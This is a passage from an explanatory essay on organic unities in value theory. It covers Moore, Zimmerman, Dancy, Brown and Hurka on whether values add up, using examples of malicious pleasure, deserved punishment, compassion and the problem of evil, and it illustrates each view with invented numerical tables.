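Sidgwick's remarks about freedom have the same weakness. He thought people would not consider any degree of freedom desirable if they were certain it did not tend to promote happiness. He may be right, but freedom could be worth nothing when it makes nobody happier and still, when it does, add more value than the extra happiness alone. Moore observed that Sidgwick's examples tend to show only that people don't call something good unless it brings a balance of pleasure. That is compatible with the third rule, under which some pleasure is necessary but more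 of it adds nothing. Even if people did praise things in exact proportion to the pleasure they bring, the most pleasant outcomes might simply tend to contain the most of other goods as well.

Schwarz defends addition by treating it as a constraint on how we describe our values. Suppose someone thinks they ultimately want only two things, being rich and being famous, and then notices that the value of being both isn't the sum of the two values. Schwarz recommends revising the list of ultimate wants. For the enjoyment of beauty, we could list pleasure at 5, awareness at 0 and their combination at 95, which add up to the required 100.

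This revision makes the sum correct, but the loss is as large as before. If the pleasure disappears, so does the combination, and the total still falls from 100 to 0. We can always add another entry for a combination, so addition in this sense is compatible with a loss of any size. Brown argues that additivity is significant only when both wholes and parts can exist independently. The combination on the revised list can't exist without the pleasure. To rule out a large loss, we would need the stronger claim that values add even when we list only goods that can exist without one another, which Moore denied.

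### Ideals that leave something out

Removing a good can also improve a whole, as with Broad's two clashing tunes, so the best possible whole may lack some goods. Still, Moore's rule in *The Ideal* was to include as many good things as possible and nothing bad or indifferent, except where this seems to make the whole worse. He thought philosophers had usually looked for the best single thing and forgotten that two great goods are often better together than either alone, even when one is clearly inferior. If one good is worth 60, the other 20 and the pair 80, the inferior good is worth including, but losing it would reduce the total by only a quarter.

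He also criticised writers of utopias for treating freedom as good in itself. Freedom may be necessary for anything very good to exist in this world, he wrote, but it has no value of its own. To test this, we would have to imagine freedom gone and everything it leads to still there, as with friendship and cheerfulness.

In *The Ideal*, Moore held that affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty include by far the greatest goods we can imagine. Suppose each is worth 100 and their values add up to 200. If neither has any value without pleasure, a world that loses pleasure loses all 200. If it loses only the awareness of beauty, the enjoyment of beauty falls in value from 100 to 5 and affection keeps its full value, so the total falls by a little under half. Losing pleasure removes more value because pleasure is an ingredient in both goods. To claim that losing awareness of beauty would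 be equally disastrous, one would have to explain why affection would be worth so little without it.

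## Pleasure in another's suffering: do parts change their value inside a whole?

If affection is worth nothing without pleasure, it may never have had any value of its own, and the value may have belonged to the combination of the two. Or affection may be good while it brings pleasure and stop being good when the pleasure disappears. Philosophers usually debate these two views using the example of pleasure in someone else's suffering, or *Schadenfreude*.

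Suppose Mary is in pain and John is pleased about it. John did nothing to cause the pain, and nobody will ever find out how he feels. Mary's pain is worth −20, and a pleasure like John's would normally be worth 5. If values add, the situation is worth −15, compared with −20 if John didn't care. John would then improve the situation by enjoying Mary's pain, and if he enjoyed it four times as much, the value of his pleasure would cancel out the disvalue of her pain.

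Most people find this absurd. Hurka, in *Value Theory*, counts it among the main objections to hedonism, which implies that a torturer who enjoys the victim's pain makes the situation better than one who is indifferent to it. A hedonist could reply that malicious pleasures are bad because of the pain they cause. Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, allows for such a reply, but the reply doesn't apply to John, whose pleasure causes no pain. The hedonist then has to say that we are misled by a habit of disapproval that is useful in ordinary life. Sidgwick explained our attachment to truth and beauty in a similar way, and his explanation is hard to prove wrong. The rest of the debate is among people who trust the judgement that John makes things worse.

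Some philosophers still hope to save summation by finding a bad part that the calculation missed. That part can't be Mary's pain, which we have already counted. In *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, Zimmerman credits Chisholm and Lemos with observing that Mary may not be in pain, and that John's pleasure would be just as malicious if he only believed she was. Zimmerman gives John's pleasure at Mary's pain an illustrative value of −10. If the pleasure in it is worth 5, the other parts must total −15 for summation to hold.

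Zimmerman considers several candidates for this hidden part. One is the pain as John imagines it, and another is the fact that he is having an inappropriate emotion. A third is the relation between the pleasure and its object, though W. D. Ross, who believed in organic unities, denied that a relation between two elements is a further element. Zimmerman finds all three somewhat plausible and doesn't insist on any of them. Adding such a part makes the sum correct without changing the size of any loss, as does Schwarz's extra entry in a list of wants.

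### Three accounts of John's pleasure

On Moore's holistic account, John's pleasure is still worth 5, but its combination with Mary's pain is worth −15. Mary's pain itself is worth −20, so the total is −30. John's pleasure makes things worse only if the combination is worth less than −5, because the first 5 points of badness only cancel the goodness of the pleasure.

John's pleasure must also be pleasure *in* Mary's pain. If he enjoys chocolate while she suffers in another town, nothing is wrong with that. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, makes the same point about Mill's view that reading poetry with pleasure is especially good. Someone who enjoys eating chocolate while reading a poem that bores them has both pleasure and poetry, but not the combination Mill valued.

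On the conditional account, pleasure in another's suffering is not itself good. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) provides a basis for this view by separating two questions that philosophers often treat as one. The first is whether something is good as an end or only as a means, and the second is whether its goodness depends on conditions outside it. A pleasure could be good as an end, but only under certain conditions.

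Immanuel Kant, as Korsgaard explains, held that only a good will is good without conditions, and that a person's happiness is good only if the person has a good will. Wanting or enjoying something gives us a reason to pursue it, but we still have to ask whether the reason is sufficient. In Kant's test, a reason is sufficient if every rational being could accept it. John's reason is that he enjoys Mary's suffering, and it is hard to see how Mary could accept that.

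If John's pleasure fails Kant's test, it isn't good, but it isn't necessarily bad. A pleasure worth 0 leaves the total at −20, the same as if John didn't care. To explain why the pleasure makes things worse, we must add that John's will is bad or that the pleasure itself has become bad. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, holds that even a thing's intrinsic value can vary with its context, so a feature that is good in one setting can be bad in another. On his view, John's pleasure could be worth −10.

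On Zimmerman's account, "John is pleased" is an incomplete state with no value. The smallest state with a value is John's being pleased at Mary's pain, which is worth −10. Summation then works because John's pleasure has no separate positive value to add.

| | Mary's pain | John's pleasure | The combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | −20 | 5 | nothing extra | −15 |
| Holistic account | −20 | 5 | −15 | −30 |
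| Conditional account, if the pleasure only stops being good | −20 | 0 | nothing extra | −20 |
| Conditional account, if the pleasure becomes bad | −20 | −10 | nothing extra | −30 |
| Zimmerman's account | −20 | no value until we add its object, then −10 | nothing extra | −30 |

When the total is −30, removing John's pleasure improves the situation by 10, whichever account is correct. Removing Mary's pain improves it by 20 if John still believes she is suffering, because his malicious pleasure remains. If he learns that she is well and stops being pleased, the situation improves by 30.

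### Moving the extra value

Hurka first compared the holistic and conditional accounts in detail in 1998. He found that they can always reach the same totals, a result he repeats in *Value Theory*. In Moore's formula, the total is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* and *b* are the values of the parts and *c* is the value that the combination adds. The conditional account can reach this total by adding *c* to the value of either part or dividing it between them. Conversely, if the parts change their values when they enter a whole, we can add up the changes and call the result *c*. We therefore can't choose between the accounts by judging the total.

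Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, illustrates this in several settings with a man who is pleased because he believes that someone admires him. The pleasure is worth 5 by itself, and Fletcher assigns values to the other person's real attitude and to each whole. We can calculate the last two columns of the table from his figures by putting all the extra value either in the combination or in the pleasure.

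| The other person's real attitude | Value of that attitude | Total | Holistic account: the combination adds | Conditional account: the pleasure is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 5 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Indifference | 0 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Loathing | −5 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

Hurka thinks the choice between the accounts makes no real difference in some cases, such as Mill's view about poetry. We can say either that reading poetry remains worthless but its combination with pleasure is valuable, or that the reading itself becomes valuable when combined with pleasure.

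In other cases, Hurka finds one account more natural than the other. If two people are equally happy and equality is good, it would be odd to say that equality makes either person's happiness better. The value seems to lie in the relation between them, as the holistic account implies. But when someone reaches an important goal after years of work, we normally say that the success makes the person's own life and activities better. Hurka thinks the holistic account fits this case less well, because it places the extra value in a whole made up of the efforts, the result and the relation between them.

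The emotions that are appropriate to a situation can also support one account over another. People sometimes keep bad news from their friends to spare them the pain of sympathising. This makes sense only if compassionate pain is still bad as pain, however good it is as compassion. Hurka makes a similar point about deserved pain. But some philosophers think that a sadist's pleasure is not good in any respect, and this view requires the conditional account. They have to accept that pleasure changes its value inside some wholes although pain does not. Hurka doesn't treat this asymmetry as a refutation, and it would be surprising if every example worked in the same way.

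The conditional account also has to explain which part changes value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Campbell Brown's question of why Mary's pain makes John's pleasure bad, rather than his pleasure making her pain worse. If her pain were worth −35 and his pleasure were still worth 5, the total would again be −30. Moore doesn't need to answer this, because he assigns the extra badness to the combination. One possible answer is that John's pleasure would be just as malicious if Mary were not in pain. In that case her pain wouldn't exist, so it couldn't be what becomes worse. This answer works fairly well for malicious pleasure, but it doesn't provide a general rule. When someone enjoys reading a poem, it is still unclear whether the reading or the enjoyment has gained value.

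### Brown's model and Dancy's reasons

Brown develops his case against Dancy in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007). He represents the value of a thing by a number that may depend on the whole to which the thing belongs. The value of a pleasure considered by itself can then differ from the value of the same pleasure considered as part of some larger situation. Brown states two conditions, which for a whole made of two separate parts *x* and *y* amount to the following:

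- **Additivism:** the value of the whole = the value of *x* in that whole + the value of *y* in that whole.
- **Invariabilism:** a thing has the same value in every whole as it has by itself.

If both conditions hold, the value of the whole must equal the value of *x* alone plus the value of *y* alone, because each part has the same value in the whole as it has by itself. Brown calls this atomism and considers it absurd, so at least one of the two conditions must be false. Moore rejects additivism and keeps invariabilism, while Dancy rejects invariabilism. Anyone who accepts that John's pleasure makes things worse, and accepts the way the model divides the situation into parts, has to reject at least one of the two.

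Brown prefers to keep invariabilism because he thinks variable values are redundant. We need to know how good each thing is as a whole, so that we can compare it with the alternatives. Dancy also gives each thing a value for every larger whole it might belong to, and Brown sees no use for these extra values.

Fletcher replies that Moore's account is no simpler. If the pleasure of feeling admired always has the same value, Moore has to evaluate each combination separately: the pleasure with admiration, with indifference and with loathing. Fletcher is right, because both accounts need seven values in this example. Moore needs one for the pleasure, three for the other person's possible attitudes and three for the combinations. The conditional account needs one for the pleasure alone, three for the pleasure in its different settings and three for the attitudes.

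Brown's other complaint, that we can do without the values of parts, is stronger. To decide whether to tell the man the truth about his supposed admirer, we only need to know that the three situations are worth 20, 3 and −10. But by this standard we can also do without the separate value that Moore gives to each combination. If the values of parts are useful, it is because they explain why one situation is better than another.

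Fletcher thinks that the conditional account explains this better, because it describes what we seem to be judging. If we learn that a man who was punished had done nothing wrong, we seem to change our minds about the punishment itself. Moore has to say that we are now evaluating something else, the punishment together with the man's innocence. This is some evidence for the conditional account, but it would be risky to base a theory of value on how people talk, because they say "the punishment was terrible" without deciding whether they mean the suffering or the whole affair.

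Dancy's own argument rests on an essential link between values and reasons: something is valuable if and only if we have reason to protect or promote it. Suppose again that awareness of beauty is worth nothing by itself, but that awareness and pleasure together are worth 100. Anyone who could save the awareness while the pleasure lasts has a strong reason to do so. Moore has to say that this is a strong reason to protect something worthless. The reason is easier to understand if the pleasure has made the awareness valuable.

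Defenders of Moore can answer that we often have strong reasons to protect things with no intrinsic value. A key, for example, may be worth protecting only because it opens the medicine cupboard. The awareness is a necessary part of the enjoyment rather than a means to it, but our reason for protecting the part may still be our reason for protecting the whole. Dancy would then have to show that we should care about the awareness for its own sake, which anyone who shares Moore's view will deny.

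Brown goes further and claims that the link between values and reasons supports keeping invariabilism. The conditional account has trouble explaining how strong the reasons should be. In the earlier example, the whole's value falls by 95 without the awareness of beauty and by 100 without the pleasure. If our reasons for protecting the two parts match these losses, and each part's value matches the reasons for protecting it, then the parts are worth 95 and 100. But the whole is worth only 100, so the parts' values cannot both match our reasons and add up to the value of the whole.

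Dancy can avoid this problem because he also rejects additivism. As Fletcher explains, Dancy thinks that a part can contribute less value to a whole than the part has in that whole, so a whole can be worth less than the sum of its parts' values, though never more. He could therefore accept parts worth 95 and 100 in a whole worth 100. But then we can't work out the value of the whole from the values its parts have in it, and we must judge the whole separately. This makes Brown's complaint about redundant values harder to answer.

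So neither argument settles the matter. The link with reasons gives the conditional account some support if we care about parts for their own sake, but it doesn't show that we do.

### Too little to have a value

Like other defenders of summation, Zimmerman has to avoid counting the same value twice. Suppose John's pleasure at Mary's pain is worth −10, and he feels it while sitting down and smoking a cigar. Sitting and smoking don't affect the value, so the whole state is also worth −10. It contains two smaller states that are each worth −10 as well: John's feeling this pleasure while sitting down, and his feeling the pleasure at all. Adding the values of these two states gives −20, although there is only one malicious pleasure.

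Gilbert Harman, Warren Quinn and Fred Feldman, among others, solved this problem by adding up only basic values. Zimmerman combines their idea with his claim about incomplete states. "John is pleased at Mary's pain" then has basic value, because none of its smaller parts has any. The version with the cigar also has value, but its extra details are superfluous, so we don't count that value again.

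In Zimmerman's view, how much detail a state must include before it has value depends on the correct theory of value. On a simple version of hedonism, the value of a pleasure is its duration multiplied by its intensity, so a pleasure with a duration of 10 and an intensity of 5 is worth 50. Even on this theory, "John is pleased" is incomplete, because it leaves out the duration and intensity. Once these are specified, the object of the pleasure doesn't matter. Someone who thinks malicious pleasure is bad will say that the state must also include the pleasure's object before it has any value.

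Zimmerman's main argument concerns the attitudes we ought to have. If something is good, it is fitting to welcome it for its own sake. When John enjoys Mary's pain, Zimmerman sees nothing to welcome, not even a small good that the rest of the situation spoils. He finds it odd to call the pleasure good while holding that we should only disapprove of the whole that contains it.

Defenders of Moore compare the pleasure to evidence that no longer supports a belief. In one of Lemos's examples, a ball looks red to you, which is a reason to believe that it is red. Then you learn that you have an eye disorder that makes green things look red. The ball's appearance stops being a reason at all, rather than being outweighed by a stronger one. In the same way, they say, the goodness of pleasure may count for nothing when the pleasure is malicious. Zimmerman replies that the comparison doesn't help them.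 The ball's appearance would have been a reason if you hadn't known about the disorder, and John's pleasure would likewise have been good in other circumstances, but it doesn't follow that his pleasure is good now.

Lemos objects that Zimmerman fails to judge the bare pleasure by itself. We are supposed to consider only John's being pleased, but Zimmerman brings in more specific states by pointing out that the pleasure might be innocent or malicious. Zimmerman answers that he mentions them to prevent a confusion. "John is pleased" leaves open what sort of pleasure it is, whereas "John is *just* pleased" means that the pleasure is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. People may find the second state good and think they have judged the first, but a malicious pleasure doesn't contain the second state.

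This is a good reply, and it shows why Lemos's argument from preferences is hard to assess. Zimmerman grants that, at least if the simple hedonism above is true, we should prefer someone's being pleased to someone's being in pain. But he denies that the bare states must therefore have value. If John is pleased, there is some more specific pleasure that has value, and if Jane is in pain, there is some more specific pain. We prefer the bare states for the sake of these specific ones, not for their own sake.

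If most pleasures are harmless, it makes sense to choose an unspecified pleasure over an unspecified pain, whether or not the bare states of pleasure and pain have any value. Lemos would say that we should ignore how likely a pleasure is to be harmless and consider the two states in themselves. It is doubtful that anyone can do this reliably, so the preference is only weak evidence for either side.

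Compassion is harder for Zimmerman to explain. Suppose Jane is pained by Mary's pain. Many people think that Jane's compassion is good and that her pain is bad. Both attitudes seem fitting at once, unlike our attitude to John. Zimmerman once treated the two examples alike, but now considers that a mistake. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that Jane's pain is bad and her compassion is good. To avoid an organic unity, he suggests that another part, her having an appropriate emotion, may be good enough to make up for the pain. He admits that he has no argument for this, but says he knows of no good reason to deny it.

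Jane's response to a death seems to matter more than her response to a stubbed toe, but if "having an appropriate emotion" has value by itself, it should have the same value in both cases. Zimmerman could make the part more specific, but the more he includes in it, the closer the part comes to being the whole of Jane's compassion. His account therefore works better for malicious pleasure than for compassion.

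Zimmerman also allows an extreme theory in which only the entire world has value, because everything smaller is too incomplete. Summation would then be true, but with only one value to add. A world with every valued thing could be worth 100, and a world with one thing missing could be worth 1. So summation over basic values, like Schwarz's version of addition, is compatible with a loss of any size when one thing is missing.

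### What happens to the parts that remain

Derek Parfit once suggested that neither pleasure nor things like knowledge have much value without the other. A good life might consist in having knowledge, love and awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. Suppose that knowledge and pleasure in it are worth 100 together but only 5 each alone. If the pleasure disappears, 95% of the value is lost, and each account describes this loss differently.

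On the holistic account, when the pleasure is lost, its value of 5 is lost along with the 90 that belonged to the combination. The knowledge is still worth 5. On the conditional account, the knowledge and the pleasure might each have been worth 50 while they were together. Losing the pleasure removes its 50 and reduces the value of the knowledge from 50 to 5. On Zimmerman's account, a state of enjoyed knowledge worth 100 is replaced by a state of unenjoyed knowledge worth 5.

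Which account we accept may affect how we should feel about what is left. If the knowledge itself has lost value, we can regret what has become of it, whereas on Moore's account we should regret only the lost pleasure and the lost combination. But the two lives compare the same way on both accounts. Zimmerman similarly doubts that much depends on accepting Moore's principle, because the practical consequences depend on how good the wholes are, and both sides usually agree about that.

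The size of the loss depends on whether unenjoyed knowledge is worth as little as 5. Hurka doubts that the intuitions behind views like Parfit's show that it is. He points out that the pleasure must be a fitting response to something worthwhile, since enjoying knowledge improves a life in a way that happily counting blades of grass does not. A fitting pleasure may be good in its own right, and knowledge may be good whether or not anyone enjoys it. If each is worth 50, a life with both is still worth 100 and looks much better than a life of mindless pleasure, but losing the pleasure removes half the value instead of 95%.

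Kant's view implies a larger loss than either of these. Suppose a person's happiness is worth 60, knowledge 30 and good will 10, and that happiness and knowledge are good only if the person has a good will. Losing the knowledge reduces the total by only 30%, but losing the good will reduces it from 100 to 0 because the happiness and knowledge lose their value too. A defender of Moore can also reach a total of 0 without the good will by giving happiness and knowledge no value of their own and assigning the other 90 to their combination with the good will.

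One missing element can remove all the value from a whole if everything else in it is good only when that element is present. Showing that an element has this role requires an argument about that particular element. Kant argued that a good will has it because the choices of rational beings are the source of all other value. Korsgaard finds a comparable argument in Aristotle, who, on her reading, thought that contemplation makes a human life worth choosing and gives other activities their point. Kant and Aristotle disagree about which good comes first, and neither holds that every good is a condition of all the others. Kant's condition also applies to each person separately, so one person's lack of a good will doesn't make anyone else's happiness worthless.

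## Deserved punishment: wholes improved by adding something bad

Kant held that happiness is worth nothing if the happy person has a bad will. Retributivists go further, holding that it is better for wrongdoers to suffer, even if their suffering has no good effects. This sounds paradoxical, because wickedness and pain are both bad, and adding one bad thing to another should make matters worse. In *The Ideal*, Moore explained how retributivists could be right. The combination of wickedness and pain may have a positive value as a whole, which we must add to the negative values of the parts.

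### Two evils together

Suppose a criminal's wickedness is worth −50 and the pain of the punishment is worth −20. If values just add, punishment takes the total from −50 to −70. Punishment is an improvement only if combining it with wickedness contributes more than 20 in additional value. If it contributes 30, the total is −40, which is still bad but 10 better than wickedness without punishment.

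Moore wrote that the two evils together may be less bad than either would be alone, which is a stronger condition than retributivists need. With a combination worth 30, the total of −40 is better than the wickedness alone but worse than the pain alone. For the total to be better than both, the combination would have to be worth more than 50. But the crime has already happened by the time anyone decides on a sentence, so the only comparison that matters is between punishing it and leaving it unpunished.

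Moore saw no reason to think that a whole made of wickedness and pain is ever good overall. For that, the combination would have to be worth more than 70. So his view gives nobody a reason to want crimes to happen so that they can be punished. But once a crime has happened, creating a second evil may be worthwhile for the sake of the whole, apart from any effect on future crime. Moore added that this gain can conflict with a greater one. For example, the money for a prison might do more good in a hospital.

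*Retribution and organic unities* (2006) points out that Moore's principle rules out any form of retributivism that treats the punishment of a guilty person as an intrinsic good. Moore counts the prisoner's pain as bad even when it is deserved, and only its combination with the crime as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this an advantage over the conditional account, on which deserved pain becomes good. If deserved pain were good, we should simply be glad about it. But a judge who believes a sentence is just may also be sorry about what it will do to the prisoner, and this mixed response seems more appropriate than gladness alone. *Retribution and organic unities* nevertheless defends Dancy's view that a thing's value can change with its context, but finds that this view also causes difficulties for several forms of retributivism.

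### The right amount of pain

Moore didn't specify how the value of the combination depends on the severity of the punishment. Hurka (2014), in *Desert*, proposes that every offence has an ideal punishment, and that the combination becomes less good, and eventually bad, as the punishment gets harsher or milder than the ideal. On this view, if one crime is twice as serious as another, its ideal punishment is twice as severe and adds twice as much value. Leaving a crime unpunished is positively bad, and worse for more serious crimes.

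The table applies this idea to a crime that deserves ten years in prison. The numbers are invented, and the pain of each year in prison has a value of −2.

| Years in prison | Wickedness | Pain | The combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | 0 | −20 | −70 |
| 2 | −50 | −4 | −2 | −56 |
| 8 | −50 | −16 | 28 | −38 |
| 10 | −50 | −20 | 30 | −40 |
| 20 | −50 | −40 | −20 | −110 |

Two years is so inadequate that the combination is still slightly bad, though better than no punishment. Twenty years is as unjust as no punishment and involves much more pain.

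With these numbers, eight years is better overall than the ten the criminal deserves. The last two years add 2 units of value by bringing the sentence closer to the ideal, but they also add 4 units of pain. So if deserved pain is still bad, as Moore thought, and small departures from the ideal sentence matter little, the best sentence is somewhat milder than the deserved one. A retributivist can avoid this result by claiming that even small departures matter a lot, or that courts should impose the deserved sentence even when a milder one would be better overall.

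Hurka thinks nobody can fix the ideal punishment exactly. For some crimes, anything from one to two years in prison might be equally acceptable. If two people commit the same crime and one receives one year while the other receives two, neither sentence is wrong by itself, but the difference between them is unjust and makes the whole bad.

Reducing the longer sentence would remove this injustice. Some opponents of the death penalty in the United States argue similarly that the country should abolish it because courts apply it arbitrarily, or more often to black murderers than to white ones. Critics find it "plainly unacceptable" to deny some people what they deserve because others aren't getting it. Hurka claims only that treating people equally improves the situation in one respect, even if it makes the situation worse in another.

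### Doubts about desert

Many people reject retribution. They think a criminal's pain is just more pain, and that punishment is justified only if it prevents crime or does some other good. On this view, the combination adds no value of its own, so the total is −70 before we count any useful effects.

One can also believe in desert without accepting Moore's account of it. In *Two Claims About Desert*, Hanna disputes the common view that it is always intrinsically good when people get what they deserve. If Hanna is right, we can agree that a murderer deserves to suffer and still deny that the suffering improves anything.

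To test Moore's account, we need a case in which suffering has no useful effects. One such case is a murderer who escapes to an uninhabited island and whom everyone believes dead. In one version he lives there happily, and in the other he is miserable. His misery can't deter anyone or comfort the victim's family. If the second version still seems better, this supports retributivism. But people will disagree about the example, and those who find the second version better may be influenced by a habit of approving punishments that protect us.

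Punishment is therefore weak evidence for organic unities. Moore was cautious about the example, and thought the distinction between value "as a whole" and value "on the whole" would hold whether or not we accept it. His examples of virtue have wider appeal, because someone who thinks it is never good for criminals to suffer may still admire compassion.

### Courage, compassion and tragedy

Moore used the term "mixed goods" for wholes that are good overall but contain something bad or ugly as an essential element. His examples include courage, compassion and the appreciation of tragedy. Compassion requires an awareness of someone's pain, and courage requires an awareness of something to endure or resist, so nobody could have either virtue without some idea of evil.

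To show that the value doesn't come from the emotion alone, Moore imagined directing the same emotion at something good. Pity is admirable when directed at suffering but not at well-deserved happiness, and defiant contempt is admirable when directed at cruelty but not at something beautiful. Contempt for beauty is another example of a bad whole whose parts aren't bad, since contempt and the bare awareness of a beautiful thing may each be neutral by themselves.

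Hurka finds four general rules in Moore's scattered remarks on such attitudes. It is good to love what is good and to hate what is bad, and it is bad to love what is bad or to hate what is good. These rules explain why compassion is good and John's pleasure in Mary's pain is bad. They also apply to attitudes toward other attitudes, so if compassion is good, then admiring someone's compassion is good too, and so is admiring that admiration. Rashdall and Brentano had stated similar principles before Moore.

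Moore's mixed goods contain the thought of an evil, but the evil need not exist. The audience at *King Lear* can respond fully to Lear's suffering even though nobody is suffering. As with beauty, Moore thought that a true belief that the object exists adds some value to the whole and a false one takes some away. The table uses invented values to represent these judgements.

| | Suffering | Compassion | Extra value from the belief | Total |
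|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real suffering that nobody pities | −40 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Real suffering that someone pities | −40 | 10 | 5 | −25 |
| Fictional suffering that someone pities as fiction | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Imaginary suffering that someone pities as real | 0 | 10 | −4 | 6 |

Compassion for real suffering raises the total by 15, more than compassion for a fictional character does. But it would be much better if the suffering were fictional. Moore therefore denied that an ideal world needs real suffering so that people can feel compassion, or real wickedness so that they can hate it. But he thought an ideal world would probably include the thought of imaginary evils, because we have no reason to believe that leaving out tragedy and compassion would improve it.

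Moore's claim that real evils always make the total negative is too strong. It is plausible for severe suffering, especially since, as Hurka explains, Moore thought that pain is a much greater evil than pleasure is a good. But suppose a stubbed toe is worth −1 and 20 people each feel sympathy worth 0.1. Their sympathy adds 2, so the total is 1. Moore could avoid this by claiming that all the sympathy for an evil, however many people feel it, is worth less than the evil is bad, but he gave no argument for such a limit.

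### Balancing off and defeat

A good whole can contain something bad without being an organic unity. If a toothache is worth −10 and the concert that distracts you from it is worth 15, the evening is worth 5, and the toothache is still worth −10. Chisholm (1986), in a book about Brentano's theory of value, calls this "balancing off" an evil and contrasts it with "defeating" one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* illustrates defeat with a person who is pained by what they believe was their own bad behaviour. Because such pain is appropriate, the whole state may be less bad than the pain alone, even though it contains no separate good to offset the pain.

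Lemos (1994), in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, sets out the definition. A whole defeats some of the badness of a part if it meets two conditions:

- The part is bad, and it is worse than the whole.
- If the whole has a good part that is better than the whole, that good part belongs to the bad part.

The toothache fails the second condition because the concert, worth 15, is better than the whole evening, worth 5, and is not part of the toothache. The guilty pain meets it, provided that the whole contains no such independent good. Lemos notes that on Chisholm's definition of a part, every state of affairs is a part of itself, so we should read "part" here as excluding the whole.

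Lemos also sees an advantage in avoiding sums of values, since to recognise defeat we only need to know what is good or bad and which things are better than others. But the definition doesn't measure how much of an evil a whole defeats. In *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, Zimmerman at least distinguishes degrees of defeat, using the value of pleasure as his example. If we apply his terms to a guilty pain worth −10, a whole worth −3 "mitigates" its badness, a whole worth 0 "nullifies" it and a whole worth 2 "inverts" it.

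By Chisholm's definition, a whole worth −40 partly defeats the badness of the wickedness, which is worth −50, but not the badness of the pain, which is worth −20 and so is not worse than the whole. With these numbers, the pain makes the wickedness less bad, though people often say that desert makes the pain less bad. If the combination were worth 60, the total would be −10, and the whole would partly defeat both evils.

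Defenders of summation can deny that this is defeat. Just as Zimmerman counts "having an appropriate emotion" as a good part of compassion, they can count "getting what one deserves" as a part of punishment worth 30. The parts then add up to −40, and punishment only balances off the crime, as the concert balances off the toothache.

This faces the same difficulty as Zimmerman's account of compassion. Hurka holds that giving a murderer the right sentence adds more value than giving a petty thief the right sentence. If so, the added part has to include the details of the crime and the punishment, which makes it hard to distinguish from the whole.

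Critics also accuse the principle of organic unities of "evaluative schizophrenia", because it asks us to welcome a whole while regretting one of its parts. In *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil* (2019), Lemos defends the principle against this charge and against the charges that it is incoherent and that the supposed examples don't support it. The first charge has some force against the claim that John's malicious pleasure is partly good, but much less in the case of deserved punishment, since a judge's mixed feelings about a just sentence seem appropriate.

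### Can God's goodness survive the existence of evil?

Philosophers have used organic unities in theodicies, which are explanations of why an all-powerful and perfectly good God would allow evil. An all-powerful God could produce good results without using evils as means, but even an all-powerful being can't create a whole without one of its essential parts. Heathwood points out that an evil could therefore be necessary for a better world as a part of it, and not merely as a cause of something good.

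Adams (1988), in *Problems of Evil*, mentions forgiveness, which requires an injury, and courage, which requires danger. Adams also discusses Nelson Pike's more general proposal that the best possible world might contain suffering as a logically indispensable part. Pike argued that atheists can't rule this out and so haven't proved that God and evil are incompatible, though he didn't claim to know that the proposal was true.

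Chisholm was similarly cautious. He thought Brentano could have said that some evils are needed to make good things better and that the rest are defeated by the wholes that contain them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that a wise defender of theodicy would admit to not knowing whether this is true of the evils in our world.

Floyd's *Organic Unities* (2019) goes further, arguing that the principle prevents atheists from citing apparently pointless evils as evidence against God. This is harder to accept because, although an evil might belong to a better whole that we can't see, a good thing might equally belong to a worse one. If we don't know what the larger wholes are like, the principle gives us no reason to expect them to improve things.

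Moore accepted that appeals to organic unity are valid in principle, but denied that they justify even the smallest evil in the world. He argued that compassion for imaginary evils can have most of the value of compassion for real ones, without the harm. Forgiveness is a harder case for him, because forgiving an imaginary injury is a mistake. He would have to say that the injury is always worse than the forgiveness is good. That seems right for a maiming, but it is less obvious for a careless insult that leads to a long friendship. Theodicies may therefore justify some minor evils.

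The worst evils are much harder to justify. In *Horrendous Evil and the Goodness of God*, Adams considers evils so terrible that they give us reason to doubt whether the life of anyone involved could be a great good to that person. An ugly patch may improve a painting, but unlike a victim, the patch has no life to ruin. If a victim's life is worth −100 to the victim, it is still worth −100 to them even if their suffering improves the universe. Adams asks whether victims who betrayed others under torture would find their lives more worthwhile if they knew the torturer was being tortured too. She concludes that a good God must defeat such evils within each person's own life, and suggests that closeness to God after death could defeat them. Her answer relies on Christian beliefs because she aims to show that those beliefs are consistent.

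*Organic Unities and the Problem of Evil* (2019), a reply to Lemos, argues that his defence of the examples may fail, and that the problem of evil may then be harder to solve than some theodicists have suggested. But a theodicy doesn't strictly need organic unities. If forgiveness is worth 12 and logically requires an injury worth −10, simple addition gives a total of 2. It does need a good that can't exist without the evil and outweighs it, and it is difficult to think of one for the evils Adams describes.

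### Removing the bad parts

If Moore was right about compassion, removing everything bad from the future could also remove something good. The amount of good lost depends on what people can still imagine. In the earlier example, replacing real suffering with fictional suffering raises the total from −25 to 10. If people then lose even the idea of suffering, they can no longer feel compassion, and the total falls to 0.

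This loss may be fairly small for a whole future. Suppose affection and the enjoyment of beauty, Moore's two greatest goods, are again worth 100 each, and compassion, courage and tragedy add another 40. A future without any idea of evil would then lose 40 out of 240, a sixth of its value. Moore's ranking of these goods doesn't support a much larger figure.

Removing an evil can also reverse the value of people's response to it. Suppose that a ruler's cruelty is worth −30 and that the subjects' hatred of it adds 10, for a total of −20. The ruler then becomes kind, but the subjects go on hating everything the ruler does. If the kindness is worth 10 and hating it is worth −10, the total is 0. The change is an improvement overall, even though the subjects' hatred now lowers the total instead of raising it.

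Retributive justice could disappear from the future in two ways. If people stopped committing crimes, the value of 30 that deserved punishment has as a whole would be lost, but the total would rise from −40 to 0. If people kept committing crimes and nobody punished them, the total would fall to −50, or to −70 if leaving a crime unpunished is bad in itself.

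## Two paintings and a piece of music: variety, order and the measurement of value

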